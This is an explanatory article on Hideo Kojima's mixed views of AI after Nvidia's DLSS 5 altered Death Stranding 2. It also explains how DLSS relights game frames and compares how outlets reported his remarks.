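# Hideo Kojima's criticism of AI after DLSS 5 was applied to Death Stranding 2

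## What happened, and the background needed to follow it

On 5 October 2026 the Japanese game director Hideo Kojima spoke on his podcast, KOJI10, about how DLSS 5 had altered the look of his game *Death Stranding 2: On the Beach*. DLSS 5 is an AI system from the chip company Nvidia that changes the lighting and materials in a game's picture to make it look more like a photograph. People had sent Kojima examples, and he said he had mixed feelings. He thought AI could easily take over jobs such as restoring old films, and he expected the technology to become standard. But he said he would not want anyone to change his own work much, because he had a reason for choosing a particular lighting setup and AI does not understand such reasons. According to GamingBolt's *Metal Gear Creator Doesn’t Like AI Tech Like DLSS 5*, he also disliked the thought of AI one day automatically doing the work of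 engineers and production teams. Parker (2026), in *Hideo Kojima Has ‘Mixed’ Feelings On DLSS 5*, presumes that he was talking about a leaked version, since nobody had announced official DLSS 5 support for the game.

### Kojima and Death Stranding 2

Kojima became famous at the publisher Konami with *Metal Gear*, a series of stealth games that began in 1987. Since the end of 2015 he has run an independent studio, Kojima Productions. He is devoted to film, and his games borrow heavily from it, with long acted scenes and well-known actors in leading roles. He has also long written about AI. In *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001) and *Metal Gear Solid 4* (2008), a group of AIs secretly controls much of the world.

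In the new studio's first game, *Death Stranding* (2019), the player controls Sam Porter Bridges, a courier who carries cargo on foot across a ruined America. The actor Norman Reedus plays Sam. In the sequel, Sam sets out to connect Australia to a communications network. Sony released *Death Stranding 2* for its PlayStation 5 console on 26 June 2025. A PC version, which Kojima Productions made with the studio Nixxes Software, followed on 19 March 2026. DLSS needs an Nvidia graphics chip and the PlayStation 5 has an AMD one, so players can use DLSS in this game only on a PC.

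The game already looked very realistic by the standards of 2025. John Linneman of Digital Foundry, which analyses game graphics technology, called it "one of the best looking games of this console generation", according to Push Square's *Tech experts call Death Stranding 2 one of the best looking games* (2025). Before the PC release, Nixxes advertised the game's "photo realistic characters" on PlayStation Blog.

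Much of that realism comes from real actors. For the main characters, the studio used 4D scanning, which records how the shape of an actor's face changes over time. Takayuki Uchida, the technical art director, said in PlayStation Blog's *Death Stranding 2* launch interview that the aim was to keep the actors' subtle muscle movements and expressions. 3Lateral, an Epic Games company that specializes in characters, helped build the digital doubles with Epic's MetaHuman technology. Kojima has also described scanning his actors and making a machine-learning "rig", the set of controls that moves a digital face, according to GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima used an AI machine learning rig*. So some AI went into the faces of *Death Stranding 2* long before DLSS 5 existed, under the direction of the game's developers.

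Kojima approached the lighting just as deliberately. About two and a half years before the game came out, he rented a studio and brought in a lighting director to teach his staff how to light a living person. GamesRadar+'s *It's no wonder Death Stranding 2's hyper-realistic visuals are so good* describes footage of the session, in which the actress Shioli Kutsuna, who plays Rainy, turns her head between a blue light on one side and a red one on the other, and her features seem to change shape as she moves. In a post quoted by TheGamer, Kojima wrote that his staff had only ever lit scenes inside a computer, and that he wanted a real reference they could try to reproduce in the game.

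The game's opening landscape copies Fonts Point, a stretch of eroded sandstone in California. Akio Sakamoto, the studio's chief technology officer, says in AUTOMATON's *We ask Kojima Productions why they’ve stuck to Decima* that his team repeatedly checked the game's outdoor light against real brightness measurements. They found that their usual methods produced too little shadow at the times of day when most of the light comes from the whole sky, so they added a map of distant shadowing to correct it.

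Kojima and his team set the game's lights, surfaces and rules, and the game uses them to draw a slightly different picture for every player. He therefore did not approve each picture as a film director approves each shot. The game has a cycle of day and night, and it draws its cutscenes (the acted scenes between stretches of play) live instead of playing recordings, so the weather, the hour and the dirt on Sam's clothes all carry over from whatever the player was doing. Kojima accepts this loss of control. In an interview reported in GamingBolt's *Death Stranding 2* (2025), he said he sometimes wants film-like backlighting in a scene, "but this is a game, not a movie". He would like players to see certain scenes at night but does not mind if they see them at another time.

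### How a game draws a frame

Unlike a film, a game has to create its images as it is played, because nobody knows in advance where the player will go or look. Each complete still image is called a frame, and showing frames in quick succession gives the impression of movement.

Work on a frame starts with the player's input. The computer's main processor works out what has changed since the last frame, such as where the characters now stand and which way the camera points, and hands the job to the graphics chip. The graphics chip then needs three kinds of information:

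- **Geometry**, the shapes of things. Games build shapes out of polygons, small flat faces that together approximate a curved surface. The opening landscape of *Death Stranding 2* has about 25 million of them, and the game switches to simpler versions of the rocks as they get further away.
- **Materials**, which determine how a surface responds to light. Wet stone reflects it sharply. Skin lets some light in and scatters it beneath the surface, which is why it looks soft, and why it is hard to imitate.
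- **Lights**, meaning the position, colour and strength of the sun, the sky, lamps and so on.

The chip uses these to work out which surface is visible at each point of the screen and what colour it should have under that light. The output is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, and a 4K screen has 3,840 by 2,160 of them, about 8.3 million.

At 60 frames a second, which the PlayStation 5 version offers in its faster mode, all of this has to happen within 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. At 30 frames a second, the limit is 33.3 milliseconds. In its announcement of DLSS 5, Nvidia compares the game's 16 milliseconds with the minutes or hours that a computer can spend on one frame of Hollywood visual effects. A film frame that takes an hour takes 216,000 times as long as a game frame at 60 frames a second.

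Game developers therefore save rendering time wherever they can. In the faster mode on the standard PlayStation 5, *Death Stranding 2* switches to simpler geometry sooner and lowers its resolution when a scene becomes too demanding. Players can't tell from the finished picture which details an artist wanted and which are compromises to save time. This matters to the argument over DLSS 5 because Nvidia's case relies on the shortage of rendering time, while Kojima is worried about the artists' choices.

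### What DLSS did before version 5

Nvidia released DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling) in 2018 to save rendering time, at first by upscaling. The game draws a picture at low resolution, which is quick, and a neural network enlarges it and fills in the missing detail. The original version needed separate training for each game, but version 2.0, released in 2020, used one network for all of them.

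Burnes (2020) describes the method in *NVIDIA DLSS 2.0*. The game supplies a low-resolution frame and motion vectors, which record how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. The system shifts its last high-resolution output along those vectors to make a rough estimate of the new picture, and the network then combines this estimate with the low-resolution frame, pixel by pixel. In the mode that saves the most time, the game draws only 1,920 by 1,080 pixels for a 4K screen, a quarter of the total.

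DLSS 3, in 2022, added frame generation, in which the network makes what Nvidia calls "entirely new frames" to show between the ones the game has drawn. With DLSS 4, in 2025, the network could make up to three extra frames for each drawn one, so a game drawing 60 frames a second could show 240. Nvidia says each extra frame took about one millisecond to generate on its best graphics card of the time, compared with 3.25 milliseconds for DLSS 3 on the best card of the previous generation. By DLSS 4.5, in January 2026, the AI could supply 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen, because the game needed to draw only a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of six.

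Judging by the game itself, Kojima Productions did not object to any of this. The PC version of *Death Stranding 2* launched with DLSS 4 and the competing systems from AMD and Intel, so a player with the right card and settings could see a picture in which a neural network had produced most of the pixels. This suggests that Kojima's objection was not simply to AI making pixels.

### Why version 5 is different

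The older features differ from DLSS 5 in their target image. To train the DLSS 2.0 network, Nvidia compared each output with a reference image of the same scene, rendered slowly and in extremely high quality at 16K resolution. It used the difference to correct the network and repeated the process tens of thousands of times. The right output was therefore the picture that ordinary rendering would have produced with far more time. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DLSS 2.0 Behind the Scenes* describes the goal as staying close to this "ground truth" and to the developer's original vision. Nvidia's engineers still judged DLSS 4's upscaling against slow, high-quality renderings of the scene.

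An upscaler can make mistakes, such as blurring a texture or leaving a ghostly trail behind a moving object. Everyone can agree that these are faults because they depart from what the game was meant to draw.

Unlike earlier versions, DLSS 5 is meant to change how a game looks. Nvidia unveiled it in March 2026, the same week *Death Stranding 2* came to PC, and presented it as a move beyond improving performance. It takes the frame the game has drawn, along with its motion vectors, and gives the scene new, more photoreal lighting and materials. Nvidia calls this neural rendering, a general term for making or altering computer graphics with a trained neural network. The term also covers upscaling, so it doesn't distinguish DLSS 5 from earlier versions. Tom's Hardware's *We got a first look at Nvidia's DLSS 5* calls the earlier uses "relatively transparent", meaning that they add pixels without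 drawing much attention.

The new element in DLSS 5 is generative AI, which produces new images, text or sound from patterns it learned in training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said DLSS 5 blends "hand-crafted rendering with generative AI". When such a model relights a face, it relies partly on what it has learned about how faces tend to look. Jon Peddie Research's *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering* contrasts a traditional renderer, which follows rules set by artists and engineers, with a generative model, which adds interpretation.

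Nvidia disputes that this takes control of the picture away from the developer. Its research paper, *DLSS 5*, lists preserving the developer's content and design intent as an aim of the system, and Huang promised that artists would keep the control they need. The company can also argue that most developers would have made better skin and hair if they had had the time, which may be true for many games. But while an upscaler's result can be checked against a slower rendering of the same scene, DLSS 5's result would have to be checked against what the artist had in mind, and more computing time cannot produce a reference image of that.

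### Mods, remasters, remakes and the uncanny valley

A mod is a change to a game made by someone other than its developer. Mods range from a new coat for the hero to a complete overhaul of the graphics. Adding DLSS 5 to a game whose developer has not included it counts as a mod.

A remaster improves the picture or sound of an existing work and leaves the rest alone, as when a studio restores an old film in 4K. A remake builds the work again, as Konami did with *Metal Gear Solid Delta: Snake Eater* (2025), a new version of Kojima's *Metal Gear Solid 3* (2004). Kojima used the words loosely on the podcast, where he wondered whether people might stop doing remakes and then gave film restoration, a kind of remaster, as his example. DLSS 5 doesn't fit either definition neatly. It alters each frame on the player's machine without changing the underlying shapes, materials and lights that the artists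 made.

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to an artificial figure as it becomes more human, until it is almost but not quite right and their liking drops sharply into unease. This drop is called the uncanny valley. Kojima mentioned it on the podcast, saying that DLSS 5 can make computer-generated characters who were close to it look like real people. He knew the problem from his own work, and had told IGN Japan that Asian faces, particularly young women's, easily come out too smooth and artificial in computer graphics. He was "quite satisfied" with *Death Stranding 2*, but wanted to do better next time.

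## What Kojima has said about AI, from 2025 to October 2026

According to *Najpierw przyjaciel, potem reklama dla Prady, teraz „mieszane uczucia”* (Wyciślak-Swoboda, 2026), Kojima talked about DLSS 5 in episode 36 of KOJI10, which he presents with Maoko Hibi of the Japanese broadcaster TBS and Yohei Miyazaki. The episode's title lists the stories behind cameos in the television drama *VIVANT* and Disney's *Zootopia 2*, along with news of his next games, *Physint* and *OD*, but doesn't mention AI or Nvidia. Kojima was chatting with his co-presenters and often hedged, with phrases such as "I suppose" and "I don't know, though", so his words should not be read as a prepared statement.

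He was also speaking Japanese. Parker notes in Kotaku that the episode was the first to premiere with official English subtitles, and the English quotations in the press appear to come from those. The quotations are almost identical, but Parker's headline has "I don't much like that idea", where GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima addresses AI after DLSS 5 hit Death Stranding 2* and GamingBolt have "the idea". Japanese speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, and subtitles have to be short, so the order of the conversation is a better guide to what he meant than a single "the" or "that".

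### The podcast exchange in order

Kojima brought up DLSS 5 himself, after a discussion of the first anniversary of *Death Stranding 2*. After his remark about the uncanny valley, he said the technology had caused "a buzz", which Parker considers a neutral word for a reaction that had divided players.

He added that people kept telling him his game didn't need DLSS 5 and that it looked "a little odd with it on". These two complaints probably date from different months. The first was already circulating in March 2026, when the game came to PC. Rasidi (2026), in *Death Stranding 2 PC Launch Adds Fuel to DLSS 5 AI Slop*, describes a viral post that contrasted one of the game's own character models with an example of DLSS 5's output. ("Slop" is a dismissive word for low-quality AI output.) The second complaint only makes sense for pictures of the game with DLSS 5 on, so it more likely dates from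 after the end of August, when an experimental version leaked.

In the remarks that the outlets quoted, Kojima relayed these opinions but didn't give his own opinion of the pictures. GamesRadar+ writes that the affair "put a bad taste in his mouth", which goes further than those remarks. According to Wyciślak-Swoboda, he instead talked about how his team constantly corrected the light in individual shots so that the actors would look their best.

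He then described DLSS 5 as one example of a broader trend, predicting that AI would be in everything, including cameras, and would improve images automatically. Up to this point he had sounded fairly neutral.

Kojima then expressed mixed feelings. He thought AI was good at colouring old films and photographs. For his own work and its lighting, he said he wouldn't want "someone changing it too much", though it would be different if AI understood his intentions.

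This is milder than much of the coverage suggests, and in one way broader. "Too much" allows for some change. "Someone" includes people, so he might object just as much to a fan who relit a scene by hand. The condition about understanding makes his objection depend partly on whether AI can know why an artist lit a scene in a certain way. He didn't name a work. GamingBolt takes him to mean *Death Stranding 2*, which is probably right given what he had said about correcting the light on the actors. But the remark came right after the talk of old films, and it would fit anything he has directed.

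Kojima said "I wouldn't like that" about AI making changes of its own accord. He said "that may be different" if he were controlling the AI in his own work, but added, "I don't know, though". GamingBolt concludes that Kojima isn't sure whether technologies like DLSS 5 will play a major role at Kojima Productions. That is a guess about the studio's plans, because Kojima was talking about who would control the AI.

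He said "this will probably become standard". The discussion then turned to remastering music and restoring films. In GamesRadar+'s paraphrase, this work still needs engineers and production teams, who use AI to speed it up. Kojima said AI might eventually "do all that automatically", and that the resolution might be even higher in a hundred years, but that he didn't "much like the idea".

### What "the idea" was

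If Kojima's remarks are read in that order, "the idea" is that AI might one day restore films and remaster music automatically, and "all that" is the work of the engineers and production teams. The aside about resolution would make little sense if he had changed the subject. By then he was no longer talking about DLSS 5 in particular, or about how studios make new games.

The headlines applied the phrase to other things. In GamesRadar+'s headline, he doesn't much like AI "taking work or control from artists". Parker's headline links the phrase to AI's failure to understand creators' intentions. Tagliaferri's article for the Italian site Multiplayer.it, *Kojima e l'IA dopo il caso DLSS 5 in Death Stranding 2*, joined two remarks into one quotation, which translates as "I don't like the idea, but it will become a standard". Kojima had made the remarks in the opposite order, and reversing them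 makes him sound more resigned than he was.

GamesRadar+'s headline makes two claims. The one about control is well founded, since Kojima said plainly that he wouldn't like AI to make changes by itself. But he said that in an earlier answer, and the headline takes the phrase "I don't much like the idea" from a later one.

The claim that Kojima is worried about jobs is an inference. He disliked the prospect of AI restoring films automatically, which would take work from the engineers and production teams who now do it. But they are a different group from the "artists" of the headline, and in the quoted remarks he didn't explain what bothered him. GamingBolt interprets the remark as being about replacing those teams. He could equally have meant that automatic restoration would leave nobody to ask why the original looked as it did, a concern he had just raised about his own lighting. The worry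 about jobs therefore comes at least partly from the people who reported his remarks, unlike the worry about control, which is based on his own words.

The stronger version is the one that spread. A month later, GamesRadar+ linked to its own story with a headline about AI "replacing artists" that no longer included the word "control".

### What he said in 2025

Kojima had been giving interviews about AI for more than a year by then. In 2025, Parker recalls, he compared its importance to the leap from 2D to 3D in video games. He had made that leap himself between *Metal Gear* in 1987 and *Metal Gear Solid* in 1998. The comparison is about the size of the change, so he could still dislike some of the results. Many people who fear AI would agree that it matters that much.

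PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima goes in hard on AI* reports that soon after *Death Stranding 2* came out on PlayStation 5 in 2025, he worried that people would "be unknowingly led into a predetermined lifestyle". The worry applies to everyone who lives with AI, whether or not they make anything, and it is close to the plot of *Metal Gear Solid 2*. Such a lifestyle would also conflict with what he wants his games to do. In October 2026, he told もぐ水 (2026), in *「作っている過程が本当のものづくり」*, that he hopes players will look up the musicians, writers and fashion they come across in a game, and that this will widen their tastes and thinking.

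His friendliest remarks about AI date from October 2025, when Wired Japan visited his studio and posted a short video on Instagram. Wccftech's *Hideo Kojima Sees Creating Together with AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that many people use AI in creative work to come up with ideas, but he thinks of it as "more of a friend". He said he would "lead the creative part" and use AI for efficiency.

Kojima was setting himself apart in that remark from people who ask AI for ideas, so even at his most welcoming he kept the ideas for himself. Still, "friend" is a warm word for a labour-saving device, and Wccftech's headline about creating together with AI makes the relationship sound closer than one in which he leads and AI assists.

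Notebookcheck's *Hideo Kojima says AI is “a friend,” not a threat to creativity* lists the time-consuming tasks he had in mind, including animation, motion capture (recording an actor's movements for a digital character) and the behaviour of non-player characters (those the computer controls). Late in 2025 he also said he was more interested in AI for a game's control systems than for its visuals. That fits his interest in non-player characters and makes it less likely that he wanted AI to design pictures.

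The list doesn't fit well with the view of Kojima as a defender of jobs. Animation is skilled work, and a task that a director finds time-consuming may be an animator's whole career. Kojima spoke of saving effort so that human creators could keep the creative lead, and he is the person best placed to keep it in his studio.

### The Prada film and "not interested"

In May 2026 Kojima starred with the Danish film director Nicolas Winding Refn in an AI-generated advertising film for the fashion house Prada. Wyciślak-Swoboda gives its title as *Satellites 2* and says it promoted a Prada event in New York. Lewis (2026), in *Despite going to space in an AI short film*, credits the film to Refn, who had already lent his face to the character Heartman in Kojima's *Death Stranding* games.

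The online reaction was harsh. Wyciślak-Swoboda attributes it partly to Kojima's games, in which AI is rarely so friendly. People who had grown up with his stories of machines secretly running the world had not expected to see him in an AI-made advertisement.

A few weeks later he gave an interview to the Washington Post. Parker quotes him as saying that "maybe AI could create art", but that he didn't think he would live to see it, and that he was "not interested in it". Carcasole (2026), in *Hideo Kojima is "Not Interested" in GenAI Art*, reports that he thought the possibility was perhaps a hundred years away, and Lewis quotes his explanation that "Art is life."

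Some of the summaries are again stronger than the quotations. Wyciślak-Swoboda reports him as saying that AI would never create real art, although he had said "maybe". Parker reports, without qualification, that he wasn't interested in AI. Carcasole and Lewis both take him to have meant art made by AI, and the context supports them, since he had just been talking about whether AI could create art. On that reading, he could still want to use AI to clean up his motion capture.

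TweakTown's *Hideo Kojima calls AI a 'janitor for creative chores'*, published after the backlash to the film, presents his position in much the same way. According to its summary, he supports AI for repetitive tasks but rejects it as an independent creator, because meaningful art needs human life behind it. The janitor phrase appears in the headline but not in the summary, which describes AI only as a tool for repetitive tasks.

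### What he added at the end of October

Kojima discussed AI art again on 30 October 2026, a few weeks after the podcast, at a press preview of a Tokyo exhibition marking ten years of Kojima Productions. Carcasole had thought in June that Kojima had probably said his final word on the subject. もぐ水 interviewed him at the preview for a Japanese games site. The interview's title, roughly "the process of making is the real craft", nearly summarizes his answer.

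GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear creator Hideo Kojima says he'll be dead by then* gives his AI remarks in English. Kojima compared AI with Photoshop and the word processor, which had also made work faster, and said that AI helps his team meet deadlines even sooner. He agreed that this is a benefit for someone who only wants a finished product.

Kojima said that the fun of drawing lies in the process rather than the finished picture. He compared it to model kits and Lego, which people enjoy putting together. He said that telling a computer to make an image again and again until it produces the right one is "not a form of creation that I find particularly interesting". The trial and error along the way gets his adrenaline going, and he doesn't want a future without it.

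The podcast quotations don't include this reason, but when Kojima said he disliked the idea of AI doing restoration automatically, he could have been thinking of the satisfaction people get from the work, as well as of jobs or artistic intent. It also gives him a second reason to object to a system like DLSS 5. His staff studied how to light a living person and then kept adjusting the lights in the game. An AI system that relights the actors in real time skips that work, even when players prefer the result.

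He was less consistent about timing. In June he doubted that he would live to see AI make art. In October he thought things would be fine for the next five to ten years, but that if AI "remains unrestricted" it might one day play a key role even in creative fields. He expected to be gone by then and wanted to pass the torch to younger people. Kojima is 63, so he would be only about 68 to 73 at the end of that five-to-ten-year period. An AI-generated film with him in it had also come out five months before his October comments, so AI was already playing a large role in at least one creative work.

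Kojima's comment about the torch is a small reversal. PC Gamer noted that during the 2025 interviews for *Death Stranding 2*, he said he wouldn't pass on the baton and would "crush" it instead. The same article calls him a master of promotion who knows how to raise an eyebrow. Kojima likes a memorable line, so a contradiction between two of them is sometimes weak evidence of his considered view.

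### Has he changed his mind?

Parker thinks Kojima has changed his mind at least once. He calls Kojima's opinion of AI "ever-evolving" and says Kojima "flip-flopped" in June 2026 by declaring himself uninterested weeks after appearing in the Prada film. In her Polish headline for the magazine CD-Action, Wyciślak-Swoboda goes from "friend" to the Prada advertisement to "mixed feelings" and concludes that Kojima can't make up his mind. She is kinder by the end of the article, where she says the technology is new and contentious enough for people to have trouble settling on one opinion.

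He may instead have held much the same view throughout, accepting AI as a tool under a creator's control but not as a creator itself. Sorting his statements by what the AI would do and who would direct it is a fair way to test this.

| Date | What the AI does | Who directs it | Kojima's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up animation, motion capture and character behaviour | Kojima | Welcomes it |
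| Late 2025 | Runs control systems in a game | The game's makers | Interested |
| May 2026 | Generates the Prada film | Refn, as the film's creator | Takes part |
| June 2026 | Creates art | Nobody; the AI is the artist | Not interested |
| 5 October 2026 | Alters his finished work | Someone else, or nobody | Wouldn't like it |
| 5 October 2026 | Does restoration automatically | Nobody | Doesn't much like it |
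| 30 October 2026 | Makes pictures from repeated prompts | The person typing | Finds it uninteresting |

In most of his recorded remarks, Kojima liked AI when he controlled it and disliked it when nobody did, or when the person in control hadn't made the work. On the podcast, he made an exception for AI he controls in his own work, which is nearly what he had said a year earlier about leading the creative part. On this evidence, "friend" and "mixed feelings" are compatible, because he was talking about different uses of AI. The supposed reversal in June depends largely on treating a lack of interest in AI art as a lack of interest in AI generally.

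Kojima's earlier statements also help explain what he meant by "the idea". In 2025 he was happy to hand parts of animation to AI, so if his objection in October 2026 was chiefly about jobs, he had changed his mind. An objection chiefly to work going ahead with no person in charge would be consistent with his earlier view, and it follows more naturally from what he had just said about lighting. He may still have sympathized with the engineers, and may not have thought of animators in the same way a year before.

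Two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the standard Kojima gave on the podcast, that people should control the AI. Someone who types prompts until the right picture appears is controlling the AI, in the ordinary sense of choosing and rejecting what it makes, but Kojima still finds this uninteresting. He seems to want people to make the work themselves and use AI only for the parts nobody would miss doing. This standard is stricter than the one from the podcast, but also vaguer, because people may disagree about which parts those are. An animator, for example, might well miss doing the animation.

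The Prada film is harder to explain because AI generated the film instead of just doing chores, and only months before, visuals had interested Kojima less than other uses of AI. If Refn worked mainly by prompting, he also used the method that Kojima would call uninteresting in October. The film doesn't break Kojima's rule about control, though, because Refn was making his own film and Kojima had agreed to be in it, whereas nobody asked Kojima before applying DLSS 5 to *Death Stranding 2*.

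Kojima could reasonably excuse taking part by saying that he was only a performer, or that he was doing a favour for a friend whose face he had used in two games. Neither excuse would make the film an example of AI as an assistant. His name and face helped advertise a kind of work that he said a few weeks later didn't interest him, and Parker's criticism is fair on that point.

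## How DLSS 5 changes a game's picture

*NBA 2K27*, a basketball game by Visual Concepts, became the first game to officially support DLSS 5 on 3 September 2026. One of the examples Nvidia uses to promote DLSS 5 is a close-up from the game of Detroit Pistons guard Cade Cunningham under the arena lights.

### From the game's frame to the finished one

The game first draws Cunningham as usual. If the player has turned on upscaling, the upscaler enlarges the frame. According to TechSpot's *Testing DLSS 5's Real Performance (No 6X Frame Gen)*, DLSS 5 starts only after that, so it works on a picture that could already be shown on screen.

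Nvidia's *DLSS 5* lists the AI model's inputs: the frame, its motion vectors, some information carried over from earlier frames, and the values the developer has set to direct the result. The pixels aren't labeled as part of a cheek or a sleeve, so the model has to infer what they show from the picture. Nvidia trained it to recognize characters, hair, fabric and translucent skin, and to tell whether a scene is lit from the front, from behind or by an overcast sky.

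The model's use of this information is easiest to see in faces. Skin reflects some light straight off its surface, which makes a nose or forehead shine. The rest enters the skin, scatters in the tissue underneath and comes out a short distance away, a process called subsurface scattering. Red light travels further through flesh than blue, so the light that comes out has a warm tint, and some of it spreads across the edges of shadows and softens them. The effect is clearest in thin parts of the body, such as an ear, which glows red when a lamp is behind it.

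Without light scattering beneath his skin, Cunningham would look like painted plastic. Games approximate this scattering with less computation than it would take to follow light through several layers of skin. DLSS 5 doesn't follow the light either, but changes the colours of the pixels to match what it has learned about how real faces tend to look in a given light. In Nvidia's launch article, it makes light show through a ramen chef's ears and deepens the shadow around his headband. Cunningham gets warmer skin, better-defined hair, and tighter shadows along his neck and collar.

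DLSS 5 makes these changes with a diffusion model, the same broad type of model as many AI image generators. A diffusion model learns by removing random noise from pictures, until it can turn noise into a convincing picture. Image generators usually do this in many steps, often on a compressed version of the picture. Nvidia's model takes a single step and works directly on the pixels, which suits a system that has only milliseconds to produce a large, sharp image.

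DLSS 5 also has to give Cunningham the same face in every frame. Image generators normally produce a different picture each time they get the same text prompt, but Nvidia says DLSS 5 is deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give the same output. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because Cunningham moves and no two frames are quite the same. The motion vectors link each part of his face to its place in the previous frame, so that his skin doesn't shimmer or drift as he turns.

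DLSS 5 carries some information forward from earlier frames, so Jon Peddie Research slightly overstates the case when it describes the model as processing each frame independently. A video generator can work on a batch of frames together and make the later ones consistent with the earlier ones, but DLSS 5 can't look ahead because a game's next frames depend on what the player does.

### Training and the three models

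Edward Liu, Nvidia's director of applied deep learning research, said at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH that DLSS 5 is a specialized version of a much larger video-generation model, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s What To Expect*. It inherited the larger model's broad knowledge of how the world looks, but lost other abilities, such as making new pictures from text, in exchange for speed.

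Nvidia trained the model on what it calls "real-world visual data", from which it learned how skin, hair and leaves look in real light. Nvidia also trained it to stay consistent with the game scene, using exact information that a renderer has, such as the colour of a surface before any light falls on it and the direction the surface faces. This training was needed because a general image generator will readily replace a developer's wall with a more plausible one.

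Neither the launch article nor the research summary identifies the real-world pictures used for training, their owners or the larger model Nvidia started from. The model learned what a realistic face looks like from those pictures. TweakTown's *DLSS 5 only takes 2D rendered frames and motion vectors as input* raises the possibility that the training data favours perfect faces, in which case DLSS 5 would push characters towards a generic standard of beauty. Outsiders could check this much more easily if they knew what was in the data.

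DLSS 5 has three models, which Nvidia calls A, B and C. According to TechSpot, Nvidia trained them separately, and each interprets the same frame differently. Tom's Hardware noted after the SIGGRAPH demonstration that they also differ in how much detail they add and how much they slow the game down. The developer picks one model or uses different ones for different scenes, while the player can only turn DLSS 5 on or off. HotHardware could not tell how the three models relate to the seven presets that modders had found in a leaked file.

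In Club386's *Nvidia unveils DLSS 5 game developer controls, stressing it respects artistic intent*, Liu explains that he offers three because these scenes have no "ground truth", so several results could make sense and the developer has to choose. Nvidia therefore accepts that the same frame can have more than one photoreal version.

### Is it post-processing?

Post-processing means changing a picture after the game has drawn it, for example by colour grading or adding artificial film grain. When critics treated DLSS 5 as a filter of this kind in March 2026, Jensen Huang told reporters that it was "not post-processing at the frame level" but "generative control at the geometry level", according to Henderson's *NVIDIA CEO Says Gamers Are ‘Completely Wrong’ About DLSS 5*. The next week he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "3D conditioned, 3D guided", according to De Meo's *‘I Don’t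 Love AI Slop Myself’*.

Huang was wrong by the ordinary meaning of the word, because DLSS 5 takes a finished frame and returns an altered one. His company, Nvidia, confirmed this within days, when the YouTuber Daniel Owen sent it questions. Jacob Freeman answered that "DLSS 5 takes a 2D frame plus motion vectors as input", according to PC Gamer's *I really thought Nvidia's DLSS 5 was going to be smarter*. Owen also asked whether the system reads the material properties that developers store in their games, such as how rough a surface is. Nvidia replied that DLSS 5 infers materials from the frame, according to Notebookcheck.

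The version that Nvidia released in September works the same way. Nvidia's launch article calls DLSS 5 "the final rendering stage" and again lists colour and motion vectors as its input. TechSpot, which tested it in *NBA 2K27*, describes a neural network pass that "post-processes the final rendered frame". Killian (2026), in *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Tested*, calls it "generative post-processing". Before the release, *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026) used a similar name, "generative neural post-processing", for the category of diffusion models that relight or restyle rendered images.

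HotHardware and Jon Peddie Research write that DLSS 5 can also use the G-buffer, a set of images in which a renderer records the underlying colour, direction, depth and roughness of every visible surface. If that were right, Huang's description would be much fairer. But Nvidia's research summary mentions such data only in training, and doesn't list it among what the model receives while a game is running. The confusion may come from the launch article, where Nvidia writes of "training to recognize" engine data such as surface colour and lighting. A model that has learned to recognize these things in a picture doesn't need the game to supply them, but it can get them wrong.

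Nvidia could have designed DLSS 5 to read G-buffers. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) lists it alongside several research systems that do. One of them, AlayaRenderer-Flash, makes 31.5 frames a second at a resolution of 832 by 448 on an H200, an Nvidia chip for data centres. A 4K frame has about 22 times as many pixels, so speed may be one reason DLSS 5 takes only colour and motion vectors. Convenience may be another, because games that support DLSS upscaling already supply both.

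Some of Huang's claims are accurate. Three-dimensional data guided the training, motion vectors come from the movement of objects in the 3D scene, and developers can have the game mark particular objects for different treatment. He told Fridman that DLSS 5 was "completely truthful to the geometry", and it does leave the game's polygons unchanged. But players see the final picture, where the model can draw new details over those polygons. According to TweakTown, Owen pointed to hair and facial details in the March preview that did not exist in the original character models.

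### What the frame leaves out

A finished frame contains much less information than the scene it came from. The brightness of a matt surface is roughly the share of light it reflects multiplied by the strength of the light that reaches it. If a pixel on a character's cheek has a brightness of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the skin there might be reflecting half of a light of strength 0.4, or a quarter of a light of strength 0.8. The game stores the share and the strength separately, but the frame contains only their product.

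A dark patch on Sam's cheek in *Death Stranding 2* could be a shadow or dirt. The rest of the picture usually helps to settle which, and a well-trained model will often get it right. It can even improve on the game, as in the March preview of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered*, where Tom's Hardware was impressed that DLSS 5 added shadows from a character's flowing hair that the game's own lighting had missed. TweakTown recounts a bad guess in the preview of *Resident Evil Requiem*, where the heroine Grace Ashcroft seemed to be wearing make-up that didn't suit her grim surroundings.

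The model doesn't receive a list of the scene's lights either. It has to estimate their position, colour and strength from their effects, and some may be outside the picture. It would probably infer two coloured lamps from a face that is blue on one side and red on the other, as Shioli Kutsuna's was in Kojima's studio session. But the frame doesn't show why someone put the lamps there. If the model blended the two colours more gently, the face might look more like an ordinary photograph and lose the strange effect that made the lighting worth studying.

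More inputs would solve only part of this. With a G-buffer, the model could distinguish dirt from shadow, and a list of lights would give it the lamps' positions. But Kojima complained that AI doesn't understand his reason for a lighting setup, and the game's data doesn't contain his reasons. A developer can turn the effect down in an important scene, but a person then has to supply the judgement the model lacks.

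### What it costs to run

In March, Nvidia needed two RTX 5090s, its most powerful gaming cards, to demonstrate DLSS 5, with one drawing the game and the other running the AI. Two months later, the system worked on one card. By September, DLSS 5 was running more than five times as fast as at the start, Liu says in TweakTown's *DLSS 5's performance has improved by a factor of 5X*, partly because Nvidia had made the model smaller.

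DLSS 5 is still slow by the standards of game graphics. TechSpot tested *NBA 2K27* on an RTX 5090 without generated frames, using DLAA, a mode in which DLSS smooths the picture at full resolution instead of enlarging a smaller one. With DLSS 5 on, the game ran at 76 frames a second at maximum settings, 78 at High and 85 at Low. It reached 240 at Low with DLSS 5 off, apparently the game's limit.

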